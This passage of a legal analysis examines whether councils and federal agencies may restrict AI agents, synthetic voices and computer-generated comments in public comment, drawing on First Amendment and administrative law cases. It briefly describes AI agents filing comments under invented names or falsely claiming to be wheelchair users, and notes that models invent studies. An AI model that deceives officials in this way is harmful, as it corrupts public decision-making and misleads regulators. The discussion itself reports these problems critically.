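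*Smith* helps a city more. The Arkansas commission would accept a complaint from the employee but not the same complaint from the union, though the employee could get help with it from the union or anyone else. A council could likewise let residents draft comments with AI while requiring them to speak for themselves. But the commission was the only audience for the grievances in *Smith*, and the union could represent its members at every later meeting about them. The resident in case B gets no later meeting, and hanging up on the agent also prevents everyone else in the room from hearing the comment.

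A city could also limit comment to people who attend in person, as many did after the abusive calls of 2023. In *Potanovic v. Town of Stony Point*, the Second Circuit found that a town did not restrict speech by opening its comment session only to people in the room. Potanovic wanted the town to include the session in its Facebook broadcast, but the court held that he could not compel the town to create a larger forum than it had chosen. The court listed plausible reasons for the choice, such as protecting speakers' privacy and keeping offensive remarks off the town's page. The order is not binding precedent, and the court relied partly on Potanovic's not having claimed that anyone was unable to attend. The resident in case B could make that claim, though a rule that applies to every absent resident would probably still be reasonable.

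The resident has a better case where the council already accepts proxies. Many councils let a neighbour read out a letter from someone who could not come. A council that allows this but refuses to let an AI agent read the same letter must explain why it treats them differently. It could say that a neighbour can answer questions and confirm that the letter is real. That is a sensible reason, but it is weaker if the resident has already confirmed the text by email, and it no longer holds if the clerk never questions neighbours who read letters.

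California's SB 1159 lets people use agents but does not require councils to accept them. The resident's right to comment comes from the Brown Act, which gives members of the public a chance to "directly address" the council. A city could argue that someone who sends software is not addressing it directly. The resident could answer that the Legislature plainly expected people to take part through agents when it amended that act. This is the more natural reading of the two provisions together, but no court has ruled on the question. A city that wants to avoid the dispute could accept the agent once the resident has confirmed the text, or read the comment into the record itself.

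## Whether a ban on AI voices regulates manner or message

The City of Sugar Land forbids speakers to play "AI" at its meetings but doesn't bar any class of people from speaking. In court it would probably defend the rule as a manner restriction, like a ban on megaphones. Someone who wanted to use a synthetic voice could reply that the city's real objection is to the content of the speech.

Whether a ban on AI voices counts as a manner restriction matters most in a designated public forum, where a manner restriction faces an easier test than a rule that excludes a class of speakers. In a limited public forum, both face the same test, so the association in case A would gain little there by proving that the ban on AI voices is a ban on AI agents. It would still have to show that the ban is unreasonable or that the city was trying to suppress an opinion.

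### Loudspeakers, signs and puppets

Samuel Saia, a Jehovah's Witness minister, gave Sunday lectures in a park in Lockport, New York, through loudspeakers mounted on his car. After complaints about the noise, the police chief refused him a new permit. In *Saia v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled for Saia 5-4 because the city's ordinance gave the chief no standards for deciding who got a permit. Justice William O. Douglas warned that "annoyance at ideas can be cloaked in annoyance at sound."

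A year later, in *Kovacs v. Cooper*, the Court voted 5-4 to uphold the conviction of a man who had used a sound truck in Trenton, New Jersey, to comment on a labour dispute. Justice Stanley Reed, writing for only three of the five, read Trenton's ordinance as banning only trucks that made "loud and raucous" noises. He pointed out that people can refuse a pamphlet but can't easily escape a loudspeaker. Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that a law against one means of communication favours the others, and that people who can't afford a newspaper or a radio station depend on the cheaper ones. The association in case A could make the same argument about AI agents, since its members work in the evening and can't afford a lobbyist.

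Neither decision gives a city much support for restricting AI voices as such, because a synthetic voice on a phone line is no louder than any other caller's. *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) is more useful because it lets a city control equipment. New York required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician, partly because neighbours had complained about volume. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 6-3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the main question is whether the government adopted a rule because it disagreed with the message, and he found that New York had not.

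Sugar Land also forbids amplification except through the city's microphones, and *Ward* upheld a very similar rule. The same sentence of Sugar Land's rules bans AI, but concern about noise doesn't explain that ban, since the clerk can turn down a synthetic voice like any other. The city would need another reason, such as wanting to hear from people directly.

The Second Circuit's *Tyler v. Kingston* (2023) is the most helpful decision for such a city. In August 2021, eight activists came to city hall in Kingston, New York, to oppose the purchase of an armoured rescue vehicle. They brought posters with slogans such as "No Tanks No Thanks!" and signs shaped like life-sized puppets. Police told them the council had banned signs from the building a few days earlier.

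The court rejected the activists' argument that a council that lets people comment on a subject can't forbid one form of comment on it. It held that a council can do so if the rule is reasonable and viewpoint-neutral. The court thought a council could plainly limit each speaker's time, or even take comments only in writing. If a council may accept only written comments, it can probably refuse synthetic voices. Kingston also didn't have to show that signs had ever disrupted a meeting, because the court thought the risk was common sense. A city could therefore ban AI voices before anyone had used one at a meeting.

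But parts of the opinion support the other side. The court preferred spoken and written comments to signs because comments make people explain and defend their positions, while signs may reduce a debate to slogans. A three-minute argument in a synthetic voice is a spoken comment. The court also noted that the activists could still speak at the meeting and display their signs outside. The resident in case C can't speak without a machine, so a ban on synthetic voices would leave that resident with much less opportunity to express their views than the activists had.

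### Recordings at the microphone

Several disputes about recordings come from school boards in Maine. In April 2022, Shawn McBreairty, who objected to some books in his district's school libraries, used part of his speaking time to play a recording of his phone call with the board's chair. The chair incorrectly told him that the board's policy prohibited recordings, then objected that the recording was vulgar. The board later banned McBreairty from its meetings for about eight months.

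In *McBreairty v. School Board of RSU22* (2022), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine temporarily blocked the ban. She wrote that playing a recording can be protected communication and that the board's changing reasons suggested a pretext. She added that the audience would have heard the chair's own well-reasoned defence of the book if he had let the recording continue. The board later paid McBreairty to settle the case, according to the Bangor Daily News (2022).

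That ruling doesn't prevent a board from adopting a written rule against recordings. In February 2023, McBreairty told the board that his lawsuit had established his right to speak "in whatever medium I want" and played a recording of himself criticising a named teacher. In *McBreairty v. Miller* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, 2023), the same judge called his claim incorrect, because the First Amendment doesn't guarantee a right to speak in any manner one likes. He had challenged the board's rule against discussing staff, and she refused to block it.

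The case closest to a ban on AI voices involves another Maine activist. Blanchard (2026) swore in *Declaration of Nicholas Blanchard* that in May 2025 he stood before the Augusta school board with his mouth taped shut while a computer program imitating President Trump's voice read his statement about the First Amendment. The recording named Blanchard as the author. He says the chair told him to use his own voice or she would have him removed, and the board went into recess before he could finish.

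The parts of the board's written policy that he quotes didn't require speakers to use their own voices. In spring 2026, a federal judge ordered the board to stop enforcing its bans on gossip and on abusive or vulgar language. The order concerned the wording of the policy, so the judge didn't decide whether the chair could insist on a natural voice.

Blanchard wrote his own text, like the resident in case C, but he could have read it aloud, so a judge might think he had lost very little. But his choice of voice was part of his message, since a plea for free speech means something different when it comes from an imitation of the president. That doesn't necessarily protect his choice in a limited public forum. The puppets in Kingston were expressive too, and the court still treated the ban on them as a limit on form.

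A council has similar freedom over video. In *I could not display a video during my public comment* (2025), the First Amendment Coalition found no California authority that requires councils to let speakers play video during public comment. A city that does allow video can control how speakers present it. The reader who raised the question described a council that accepts video only if speakers submit it in advance and play it through city equipment. The equipment failed, and the council made its decision without seeing the reader's video. A council could accept AI-voiced comments on the same terms, but it should have the text ready to read aloud in case the equipment fails.

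The first reader's council instead wanted to keep allowing video but ban advertisements for council candidates. That rule depends on the subject of the video. It might still be reasonable at a meeting about city business, but a court should examine it more closely, because incumbents would be keeping out their rivals' advertisements.

### Calls that use an artificial voice

Legislators have regulated machine voices on the telephone for more than thirty years. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally prohibits calls to homes that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. It also restricts the use of such voices in calls to mobile phones. Several states have their own laws on these calls. Courts have mostly upheld these laws when they regulated the method of calling, and struck them down when they singled out calls about particular subjects.

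In *Moser v. FCC* (1995), the Ninth Circuit upheld the federal ban on recorded calls to homes. The court treated the ban as content-neutral and accepted Congress's finding that such calls were a nuisance and an invasion of privacy. Callers could still speak to people live, or play a recording after a live introduction or with prior consent.

In *Van Bergen v. Minnesota* (1995), a candidate for governor wanted to use recorded calls in his campaign. Minnesota allowed such calls if the recipient had consented or a live operator came on first, and it exempted some callers, including schools calling parents and businesses calling their customers. The Eighth Circuit upheld the law because the exemptions depended on the caller's existing relationship with the recipient, not on what the caller said. The state could restrict the machine even though it delivered the candidate's own political message.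 A city could cite the decision against the resident in case B, who approved every word the agent would deliver.

South Carolina banned unsolicited recorded calls that sold something or were "of a political nature". State agents arrested Robert Cahaly, a political consultant, in 2010 over recorded calls to voters. In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), the Fourth Circuit struck down the law as content-based because a call's subject determined whether it was legal. The state could have protected privacy by limiting the hours for calls, making callers identify themselves, or keeping a do-not-call list. The law also allowed unlimited recorded calls on other subjects, which would have disturbed people just as much.

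The Seventh Circuit upheld Indiana's robocall law in *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (2017), although the law stopped a veterans' group from making recorded political calls. Judge Frank Easterbrook found that the law's exceptions concerned whom a caller could reach, not what the caller could say. He added that every unwanted call uses up some of the recipient's time and mental energy. A city that wants to restrict AI voices should therefore write a rule that, like Indiana's, does not depend on what is said. A ban on all synthetic voices would probably count as a manner restriction, but a ban on synthetic voices discussing housing or elections would not.

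In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court considered an exception to the federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones. Congress had exempted calls collecting debts owed to or guaranteed by the government, but not calls asking for campaign donations. Six justices found that this difference violated the First Amendment. But seven justices voted to remove the exception and keep the ban, so the political consultants still couldn't make their calls. The association in case A could face a similar result. If a city banned AI agents but let them deliver comments supporting new apartments, a court might order the city to exclude them all.

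The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Weeks earlier, a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The ruling has had less force since *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts hearing private suits under the act don't have to follow the commission's interpretations, though they should give them appropriate respect. A court would probably still agree with this one, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

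### A phone at home and a line open to callers

The 1991 act would not normally stop an agent from calling a council's comment line, because the line isn't a home or mobile phone. Cases about the act help a city defend its rule by showing that courts see a machine voice as a manner of speaking. They help less in showing that the city has a good enough reason for the rule.

The courts in those cases were protecting people from calls they hadn't asked for. The Supreme Court has long given special weight to privacy at home, and in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988) it let a Wisconsin town ban picketing aimed at a particular house. A council invites calls to its comment line, so those calls don't intrude on anyone at home, and each takes three minutes whether a person or a machine is speaking. A city would have to justify a ban on AI voices with other interests, such as saving slots for residents or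 hearing directly from the people affected.

A council's interest in restricting synthetic voices may be weaker than the states' interest in the robocall cases, but the council may also face an easier legal test. Forum doctrine did not apply in those cases, because the calls went to private phones. Courts used at least intermediate scrutiny, so the states had to point to a significant interest. In a limited public forum, a council's rule need only be reasonable, so the council could probably restrict synthetic voices for reasons that would not have justified Indiana's law.

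The call laws also suggest a rule that would burden people less than a ban. Indiana and Minnesota let a recording play after a live operator introduced it and the recipient agreed to listen. A council could let a resident come on the line, give a name or an alias, and say that an agent will deliver the resident's comment. The resident in case B might manage that during a break at work, even if the job left no time to wait for the agenda item. In case A, someone at the association would have to know that the agent was calling. But the introduction shouldn't have to be spoken, because the resident in case C couldn't give a spoken one.

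### When a rule about speakers is a rule about messages

A rule against AI agents restricts speech based on who is speaking, and the Supreme Court has been suspicious of such rules. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Citizens United* that restrictions based on a speaker's identity are "all too often simply a means to control content." He also recognised a narrow class of cases, involving schools, prisons, the armed forces and the civil service, in which the Court had let government restrict certain speakers so that it could perform its own functions. A city could argue that running a council meeting is such a function.

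*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) shows that a court can find that a rule about speakers targets a disfavoured message. Vermont barred drug companies from using pharmacy records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor their marketing to those doctors, but let researchers and others use the same records. In its findings, the legislature complained that the companies' marketing was one-sided and worked against the state's goals. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6-3, holding that it burdened "disfavored speech by disfavored speakers." The Court added that government may not silence speech because it is too persuasive.

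A city should therefore be careful about the reasons it records for a ban. If its council found that AI agents mostly oppose new housing, or that their arguments were winning too many votes, the association could cite *Sorrell* against it. The findings in SB 1159 are much safer, because the risk they describe doesn't depend on which side the agents take.

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town let political signs be larger and stay up longer than the signs a small church used to direct people to its services. The Supreme Court struck down the rules because they depended on what a sign said, even though the town wasn't hostile to the church. Justice Clarence Thomas added that a rule isn't content-neutral merely because it distinguishes between speakers, and that strict scrutiny applies if lawmakers' preference for some speakers reflects a preference for what they say.

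A law can treat speakers differently and still be content-neutral. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. The law favoured broadcasters because of how they transmitted their programmes, not because of what they broadcast. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld a law that singled out TikTok, because Congress was concerned about a foreign adversary's access to users' data rather than about what users posted. A city defending a ban on AI agents would say that software, unlike people, can register for every speaking slot in seconds.

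The wording of a rule may decide whether that defence works:

| Rule | What the clerk must look at | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic or recorded voices | How the comment sounds | Manner restriction |
| Only natural persons may address the council | Who is speaking | Speaker-based, and neutral unless the city was aiming at a message |
| No comments written by AI | Where the words came from | Speaker-based, though in practice the clerk may judge by the words |
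| No AI imitations of elected officials | Whose voice the machine copies | Probably content-based |
| No AI comments about zoning | The subject | Content-based |

The third rule would cause the most trouble. It would apply even when a resident read the text aloud, so it doesn't regulate how anyone delivers a comment. The clerk would usually have only the words to judge by. The Supreme Court held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that a rule about signs isn't content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. But a clerk who decides that a comment is too fluent to be the speaker's own is judging its content in a way that no one can check.

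The rule against imitating officials would have covered Blanchard's recording, even though nobody could have thought that President Trump was addressing the Augusta school board. If a council wants to prevent confusion, requiring speakers to say that a voice is synthetic would do so and leave room for satire.

Any of these rules might affect one side more than the other. Perhaps most of the agents that call a particular council are opposed to apartments. This wouldn't be enough to prove discrimination. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a Massachusetts law kept people away from the entrances of abortion clinics, and the Court held that it wasn't content-based merely because it mostly affected speech about abortion. (The Court still struck it down, because it burdened more speech than necessary.)

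### Rules adopted after one offensive comment

Many councils will first consider a ban on AI voices after a call like the one in Austin, in which a voice reportedly claimed to be AI after a racist comment. A challenger could cite that timing as evidence that the ban targets a viewpoint. The Sixth Circuit's *Boddy v. Grech* (2026) draws on two Supreme Court decisions for the principle that giving offence is a viewpoint. A council may not ban racist opinions directly, and banning AI voices to avoid hearing them would be an attempt to do so indirectly.

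Timing alone probably wouldn't be enough to show that a ban targets a viewpoint. The activists in Kingston claimed that the council had banned signs because it knew they were coming. The trial court rejected this because the ban covered all signs and stayed in force after the meeting, and the complaint didn't allege selective enforcement. The Second Circuit didn't decide the point because the activists had dropped it, but it noted that the council's reason for adopting the ban would be relevant to viewpoint discrimination.

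Akron, Ohio, limited public comment in January 2024 after months of long meetings. Signal Akron's *Restrictions on public speakers at Akron City Council are legal* reports that meetings averaged more than two hours between the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and the new rules, and have since averaged less than 40 minutes, with fewer than five speakers. A federal judge upheld the limits, although he thought the plaintiff's planned comments were probably protected speech.

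A city could also cite *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court held that the possible motives of some members of Congress were not a reason to strike down an otherwise valid law against burning draft cards. A challenger would answer with *Cornelius*, in which the Court let a claim of hidden viewpoint discrimination go forward. The outcome would depend on evidence of the council's motive. If the mayor announced that the council was banning AI voices because of "that disgusting call" and the council had never worried about slots before, the association would have a fair case. The city would do better if its staff had already reported that one person could book all ten slots with software.

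A council can respond to an offensive comment without banning anything. Amy Ackerman, a lawyer who has written about hateful calls to California councils, describes a San Diego County rule that let the board chair tell a speaker that the county did not condone discriminatory remarks. A federal trial court held that the chair's statement was the government's own speech. The ruling is no longer binding, because the Ninth Circuit found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, but Ackerman still finds its reasoning persuasive. A chair could make the same statement after an AI call.

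### Neutral rules that officials enforce against critics

*Ison v. Madison Local School District* (2021) arose after an Ohio school board let staff carry guns following a school shooting. Opponents objected at the board's meetings, and its president had one of them removed. The board's policy let him stop comments that were "abusive," "personally directed" or "antagonistic." The Sixth Circuit held that these restrictions discriminated by viewpoint because they let officials silence speakers for criticising or offending them. It upheld the policy's requirement that people register in person before a meeting, because this applied to everyone whatever they planned to say.

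The Eleventh Circuit reached a similar result in *Moms for Liberty v. Brevard Public Schools* in October 2024, ruling against a Florida school board that let its chair interrupt "abusive", "personally directed" or "obscene" comments, according to the ABA Journal's *Moms for Liberty wins constitutional challenge to school board's comments policy*. The court also thought it was unreasonable for the board to stop a parent from reading aloud from a school library book while complaining about it, because this prevented people from discussing what they had come to discuss. In January 2025, a federal judge ordered the board to stop enforcing its policy, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Brevard County School Board can’t enforce public comment policy moving forward* (2025).

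A ban on AI voices could have the same problem. Suppose a city wants to buy an AI system to answer its emergency phone line, and a resident brings a recording to the council meeting of the system sending an ambulance to the wrong street. Under Sugar Land's rule, the chair could stop the resident from playing it, even if the vendor had demonstrated the same system to the council an hour earlier. The city would struggle to show that this was reasonable.

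Words such as "robotic" or "artificial-sounding" would also give a chair too much discretion. Bernstein Shur's *New Federal Ruling Reshapes Public Comment Rules for Maine Municipalities* explains that the judge in Blanchard's case rejected a ban on "gossip" partly because the board gave no objective standard for identifying it. Johnson studied the rules of 83 New England towns and cities and found that many mix neutral limits with vague demands for civility, which makes abuse easier. Sugar Land's list does this too by putting AI alongside "irrelevant" comments and comments "tending to incite outbursts".

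Labeling AI speech disruptive also does not show that it disrupts a meeting. In *Norse v. City of Santa Cruz*, a man was ejected from a council meeting after giving a brief, silent Nazi salute. The city argued that any breach of its decorum rules was a disturbance. As Ackerman recounts, the Ninth Circuit answered that "actual disruption means actual disruption." A city in that circuit may still forbid recordings as a rule about the form of speech, but it would have trouble removing a quiet speaker on the ground that a synthetic voice is disruptive by definition.

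Officials can discriminate by viewpoint if they apply even a clear and valid rule to only one side. In *Pollak v. Wilson*, a judge upheld a Wyoming school board's policy against discussing personnel matters but found that the board had enforced it unconstitutionally. The board had stopped Pollak from talking about particular staff members while letting others do so, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Judge* (2024). Blanchard makes a similar claim about Augusta. He says the chair repeatedly cut him off for negative remarks but let another speaker criticise him personally at two meetings. According to him, she explained at one meeting that the policy was "only that we won't speak negatively."

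In *Boddy v. Grech*, the written policy was neutral and the president of the Xenia, Ohio, school board claimed to have applied it neutrally. Darbi Boddy had five minutes to speak, but the president interrupted her after 28 seconds and took away the microphone about a minute later. The president testified that Boddy was starting to call people names and had addressed the superintendent instead of the board, and that she disliked Boddy's tone. The Sixth Circuit compared this testimony with the video, which showed Boddy reading calmly from a prepared text, and ordered the trial court to protect Boddy's right to speak while the case continued.

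A clerk who cuts off a caller for having a synthetic voice would be giving a reason much like the president's complaint about tone. The recording might undermine that reason by showing that the voice sounded ordinary, or that the clerk had let a similar one praise the mayor ten minutes earlier. Even if the clerk also disliked the comment, the city would not necessarily lose. The Sixth Circuit noted that there is no viewpoint discrimination if the official would have done the same thing without the improper motive, and that a jury should usually decide this when the evidence is mixed. A city that cuts off every synthetic voice and logs each decision would be in a much stronger position than one that cuts them off only when somebody complains.

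### Time limits for every speaker

A limit on speaking time is the safest rule for a council worried about AI agents. The clerk doesn't have to identify which speakers are machines, and courts have upheld such limits many times. In *Kindt v. Santa Monica Rent Control Board* (1995), the Ninth Circuit approved a limit of three minutes per item at the end of each meeting. California's Brown Act expressly lets councils limit both the time for each speaker and the total time for an issue. A time limit easily meets the test for a limited forum and would probably pass in a designated one too.

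A three-minute limit per voice won't stop an operator from sending ten agents. The council should instead allow each person or organisation behind the comments one turn per item. The association in case A would then get three minutes whether it sent its president or fifty agents, and its members could still call in for themselves. Sugar Land already encourages large groups to choose a spokesperson, and a council could require the same of agents' operators without banning anyone.

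An operator could evade this by registering under invented names. The in-person registration that the Sixth Circuit upheld in *Ison* would make that harder, but it would shut out residents who work nights. Emailing a confirmation link would burden them less. When more people sign up than the council can hear, it could draw names at random, so using software to sign up first would give no advantage.

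Chairs can misuse time limits too. In Augusta, the limit varied from two to five minutes depending on how many people had signed up, which is reasonable if the same limit applies to everyone at a meeting. But Blanchard says that in June 2025 the chair used up half his time by interrupting him, refusing to explain what was wrong with his remarks, and waiting in silence until the buzzer sounded. A council can prevent such misuse by stopping the clock whenever the chair speaks and by giving extra minutes only when the published rules provide for them. It should give extra time to people who need it because they type into a speech device.

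## Whether agencies may disregard AI-written comments

A council meeting may have only ten speaking slots, but a government website can store as many comments as people send. An agency therefore can't justify turning away AI agents by saying they would take someone else's turn. The Constitution lets officials choose whom to listen to, but Congress requires most federal agencies to consider public comments when they make rules, so those agencies have less freedom to ignore what they receive.

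### From proposal to final rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule, usually in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The agency must then give "interested persons" a chance to submit "data, views, or arguments", which it normally collects in an online file called a docket. It must consider the relevant material in those comments and, when it adopts the rule, publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Exceptions include rules on military and foreign affairs and cases where the agency has good cause to skip the process.

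The act does not expressly require agencies to respond to comments. Courts inferred that duty because a judge otherwise has no way to tell whether an agency considered a comment. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Roughly, a comment is significant if it makes a relevant point that, if correct, would require a change in the rule. A comment that says only "I oppose this rule" is not significant in this sense, however many people send it.

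Courts enforce the duty to respond to significant comments. In 1977 the Second Circuit refused to enforce a federal rule on smoked fish, partly because the Food and Drug Administration had not answered comments that the required heating would ruin whitefish. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut air pollution that drifts across state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and five justices thought the EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer.

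### Whether an AI agent is an "interested person"

The act defines "person" to include individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and other organisations. The word "include" means the list is not complete, but a court would be unlikely to add software. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a consultants' report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, warns that the phrase "interested persons" may raise legal issues for computer-generated comments. The ACUS recommendation that followed, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), repeats the warning but does not resolve the issues.

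Usually, though, an agent files comments on someone's behalf. Suppose the EPA proposes a rule on rainwater runoff from building sites, and the property owners' association in case A has told its agent to oppose every federal rule that would raise its members' costs. The agent notices that the EPA's estimate counts the same saving twice and files a comment in the association's name without anyone there reading it.

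The association is a "person" under the act's own definition, and its members would bear the costs. The act specifies who may take part but not who must write the comment. The law professor Nina Mendelson made a similar point about form letters in a statement attached to ACUS's recommendation. She wrote that well-funded companies usually hire lawyers to draft their comments, and everyone still treats the comments as the companies' own. A company normally approves its lawyer's draft, and the association did not approve its comment, but the act doesn't mention approval either. The association's claim to be heard is therefore stronger under the act than in a free speech case, where a court might ask whether the association had said anything about double counting.

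A comment that an agent files with no operator behind it, or under an invented name, has a much weaker claim to consideration. Many comments will be hard to classify because people may comment on federal rules anonymously.

### When the argument is good

If the EPA ignored the comment because an AI wrote it, a court would ask whether the final rule was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court held the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency may not entirely fail to consider an important aspect of the problem, and the double-counted saving is a flaw in the estimate whether an engineer or an AI model found it. Because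 the comment identified the flaw, the EPA also could not claim that nobody had pointed it out.

In an essay in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Technology and Public Commenting*, Steven Balla, a political scientist who has studied mass comments for years, also says that agencies must respond to the substance of comments regardless of who submitted them.

The EPA's best argument is that the act requires it to consider only what interested persons submit. That might work for a comment that nobody stands behind, but no court appears to have accepted it. Courts also generally let a challenger rely on a point that someone else raised with the agency, so a building firm that never commented could sue over the rule using the association's comment. Ignoring the comment would spare the EPA from writing a paragraph in response, but a court might then set aside the rule. The risk would be lower if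 another commenter had made the same point and the agency had answered that one, because judges overlook errors that made no difference.

The act lets the public submit "data, views, or arguments," and AI authorship matters more for some of these than for others. An agency can test an argument by following its reasoning, so its author is irrelevant, but data need a source. AI models sometimes invent studies, and an agency may discount a figure it cannot trace, whether an AI or a person supplied it.

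An agency learns something from a view, unlike an argument, only if somebody holds it. Mendelson argued that public feeling is relevant to many rules, for example when an agency considers how much nearby accessible bathrooms matter to the dignity of wheelchair users, but not to whether a species is endangered. She added that it should matter when a comment about the bathrooms comes from a wheelchair user. If an AI agent writes "as a wheelchair user" on behalf of nobody, the comment is false evidence, and an agency that finds this out can reasonably disregard it. A policy of disregarding all AI-written comments would be hardest to defend for arguments, which current models are best at supplying.

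### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

The largest influx of automated comments came before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost 22 million comments arrived before the deadline and another three million after it. Only about 6%, or roughly 1.3 million, were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second.

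Published figures for the fake comments differ because they count different things. New York's attorney general put the total at about 18 million. Balla and colleagues count 9.3 million comments under false identities, more than seven million of them from one submitter, the college student who invented names. That student's comments made up about 35% of the docket. The Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems* explains that all 9.3 million opposed the repeal. The law professor Richard Pierce, in another statement attached to ACUS's recommendation, wrote that the two sides had about equal numbers of fakes, which fits a total near 18 million. Internet providers paid consulting firms $8.2 million to generate comments supporting the repeal.

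Some comment-writing software has been crude. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) counted 325,498 copies of a form letter built like the word game Mad Libs, with different phrases filling the blanks in a fixed frame. The paper noted that such a letter is not necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed it. Analysts could spot these letters by their shared frame, but a current AI model could write as many with no common wording.

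The millions of form letters seem to have made little legal difference, and a few comments that made arguments had more effect in court. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but sent parts of it back, one of them because the agency had not addressed public safety concerns raised by Santa Clara County, California, and others.

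The volume of comments burdened the agency. Randolph May, who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, told ACUS in a statement that it often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for comments with useful information. Storing comments is cheap, but staff must spend time finding the significant ones.

Balla and colleagues nevertheless concluded that mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments were not a crisis. They wrote that such comments "have not been found to violate federal law", and they knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. Their work drew on 2020 interviews with staff at four rulemaking agencies and the agency that runs the federal comment system, a group they did not present as representative. It was published in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so its evidence on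 harm is old. Their finding about the law is also narrower than it may sound, since ACUS warned that filing under another real person's name may lead to criminal prosecution.

Rulemaking is not a vote, as the statements to ACUS agree. Pierce thought the number of comments on each side should have no influence at all. Mendelson thought a large number could be a "yellow flag" that leads an agency to find out how strongly a community feels, and that such comments deserve at least a brief answer. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the act does not require agencies to consider volume. A federal agency that received the 20,000 South Coast emails could lawfully have ignored how many there were. The emails may have mattered in California because they went to a board that includes local elected officials, who have their own reasons to care how many letters they receive.

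### What ACUS recommended

ACUS adopted Recommendation 2021-1 on 17 June 2021. ACUS recommendations are not binding (ACUS, *Adoption of Recommendations*, 2021), but this one is the closest thing federal agencies have to common guidance on this issue.

ACUS recommended that agencies use software to group identical letters in mass comment campaigns. It also suggested letting organisers file one comment with many signatures, and posting a single example of a letter that thousands of people sent. An agency that posts only one example should still report the full count and explain how people can confirm that it received their letters.

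ACUS defined computer-generated comments as those whose substantive content was produced by software rather than people. The definition covers the association's comment about double counting and a comment that a model wrote and a resident then approved. ACUS recommended that agencies flag such comments where feasible, or display or store them separately, and say so in the docket. It also recommended that agencies with their own comment sites consider a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a commenter is human. When an agency publishes a final rule, it should identify any comments it relied on that it knows are computer-generated. This last recommendation assumes that an agency may rely on such comments, but ACUS expressly left open how much weight they deserve.

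People whose names appear on comments they did not submit should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. A forged comment may still contain a useful point, and if an agency relies on one it knows is forged, it should keep an anonymous version in the docket.

This advice fits the act well. An agency that moves an AI-written comment to a separate folder, reads it and answers any good point in it has met its duty, whatever a court later decides about interested persons. The human check fits less well with how the federal system works. Regulations.gov, the website where most agencies collect comments, has a human check on its form, but it also has an interface that lets organisations submit comments in bulk by software. An agent with access to that interface would not have to pass for a person.

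### Counting and sorting comments in 2026

The comment counts on regulations.gov were unreliable until September 2026 because anyone could inflate them, even without AI. The form asked anyone who attached a file how many people or entities the comment represented, accepted any number up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal to change federal grant rules, when the agency had posted fewer than 165,000.

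The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and rewrote the description of the count on 10 September, but it did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad then compared comments received with comments posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules, and the two numbers were close for most of them. But a maintenance order for one Airbus Canada aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that someone had inflated the number received, though they could think of no other explanation. Large gaps can have innocent causes. The EPA, for example, posts a single letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

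Marcum and Paine found that agencies published about 279,000 comments a year on regulations.gov from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few dockets account for much of the total, and dockets with thousands of comments are becoming more common. Most of the growth in comments predates capable AI agents.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses comments with a generative AI tool, and several other agencies are using or testing AI for the same work, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a news summary that the Society of Environmental Journalists posted in August 2026. In it, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI's help. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a related concern that agencies may find it harder to explain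 their decisions.

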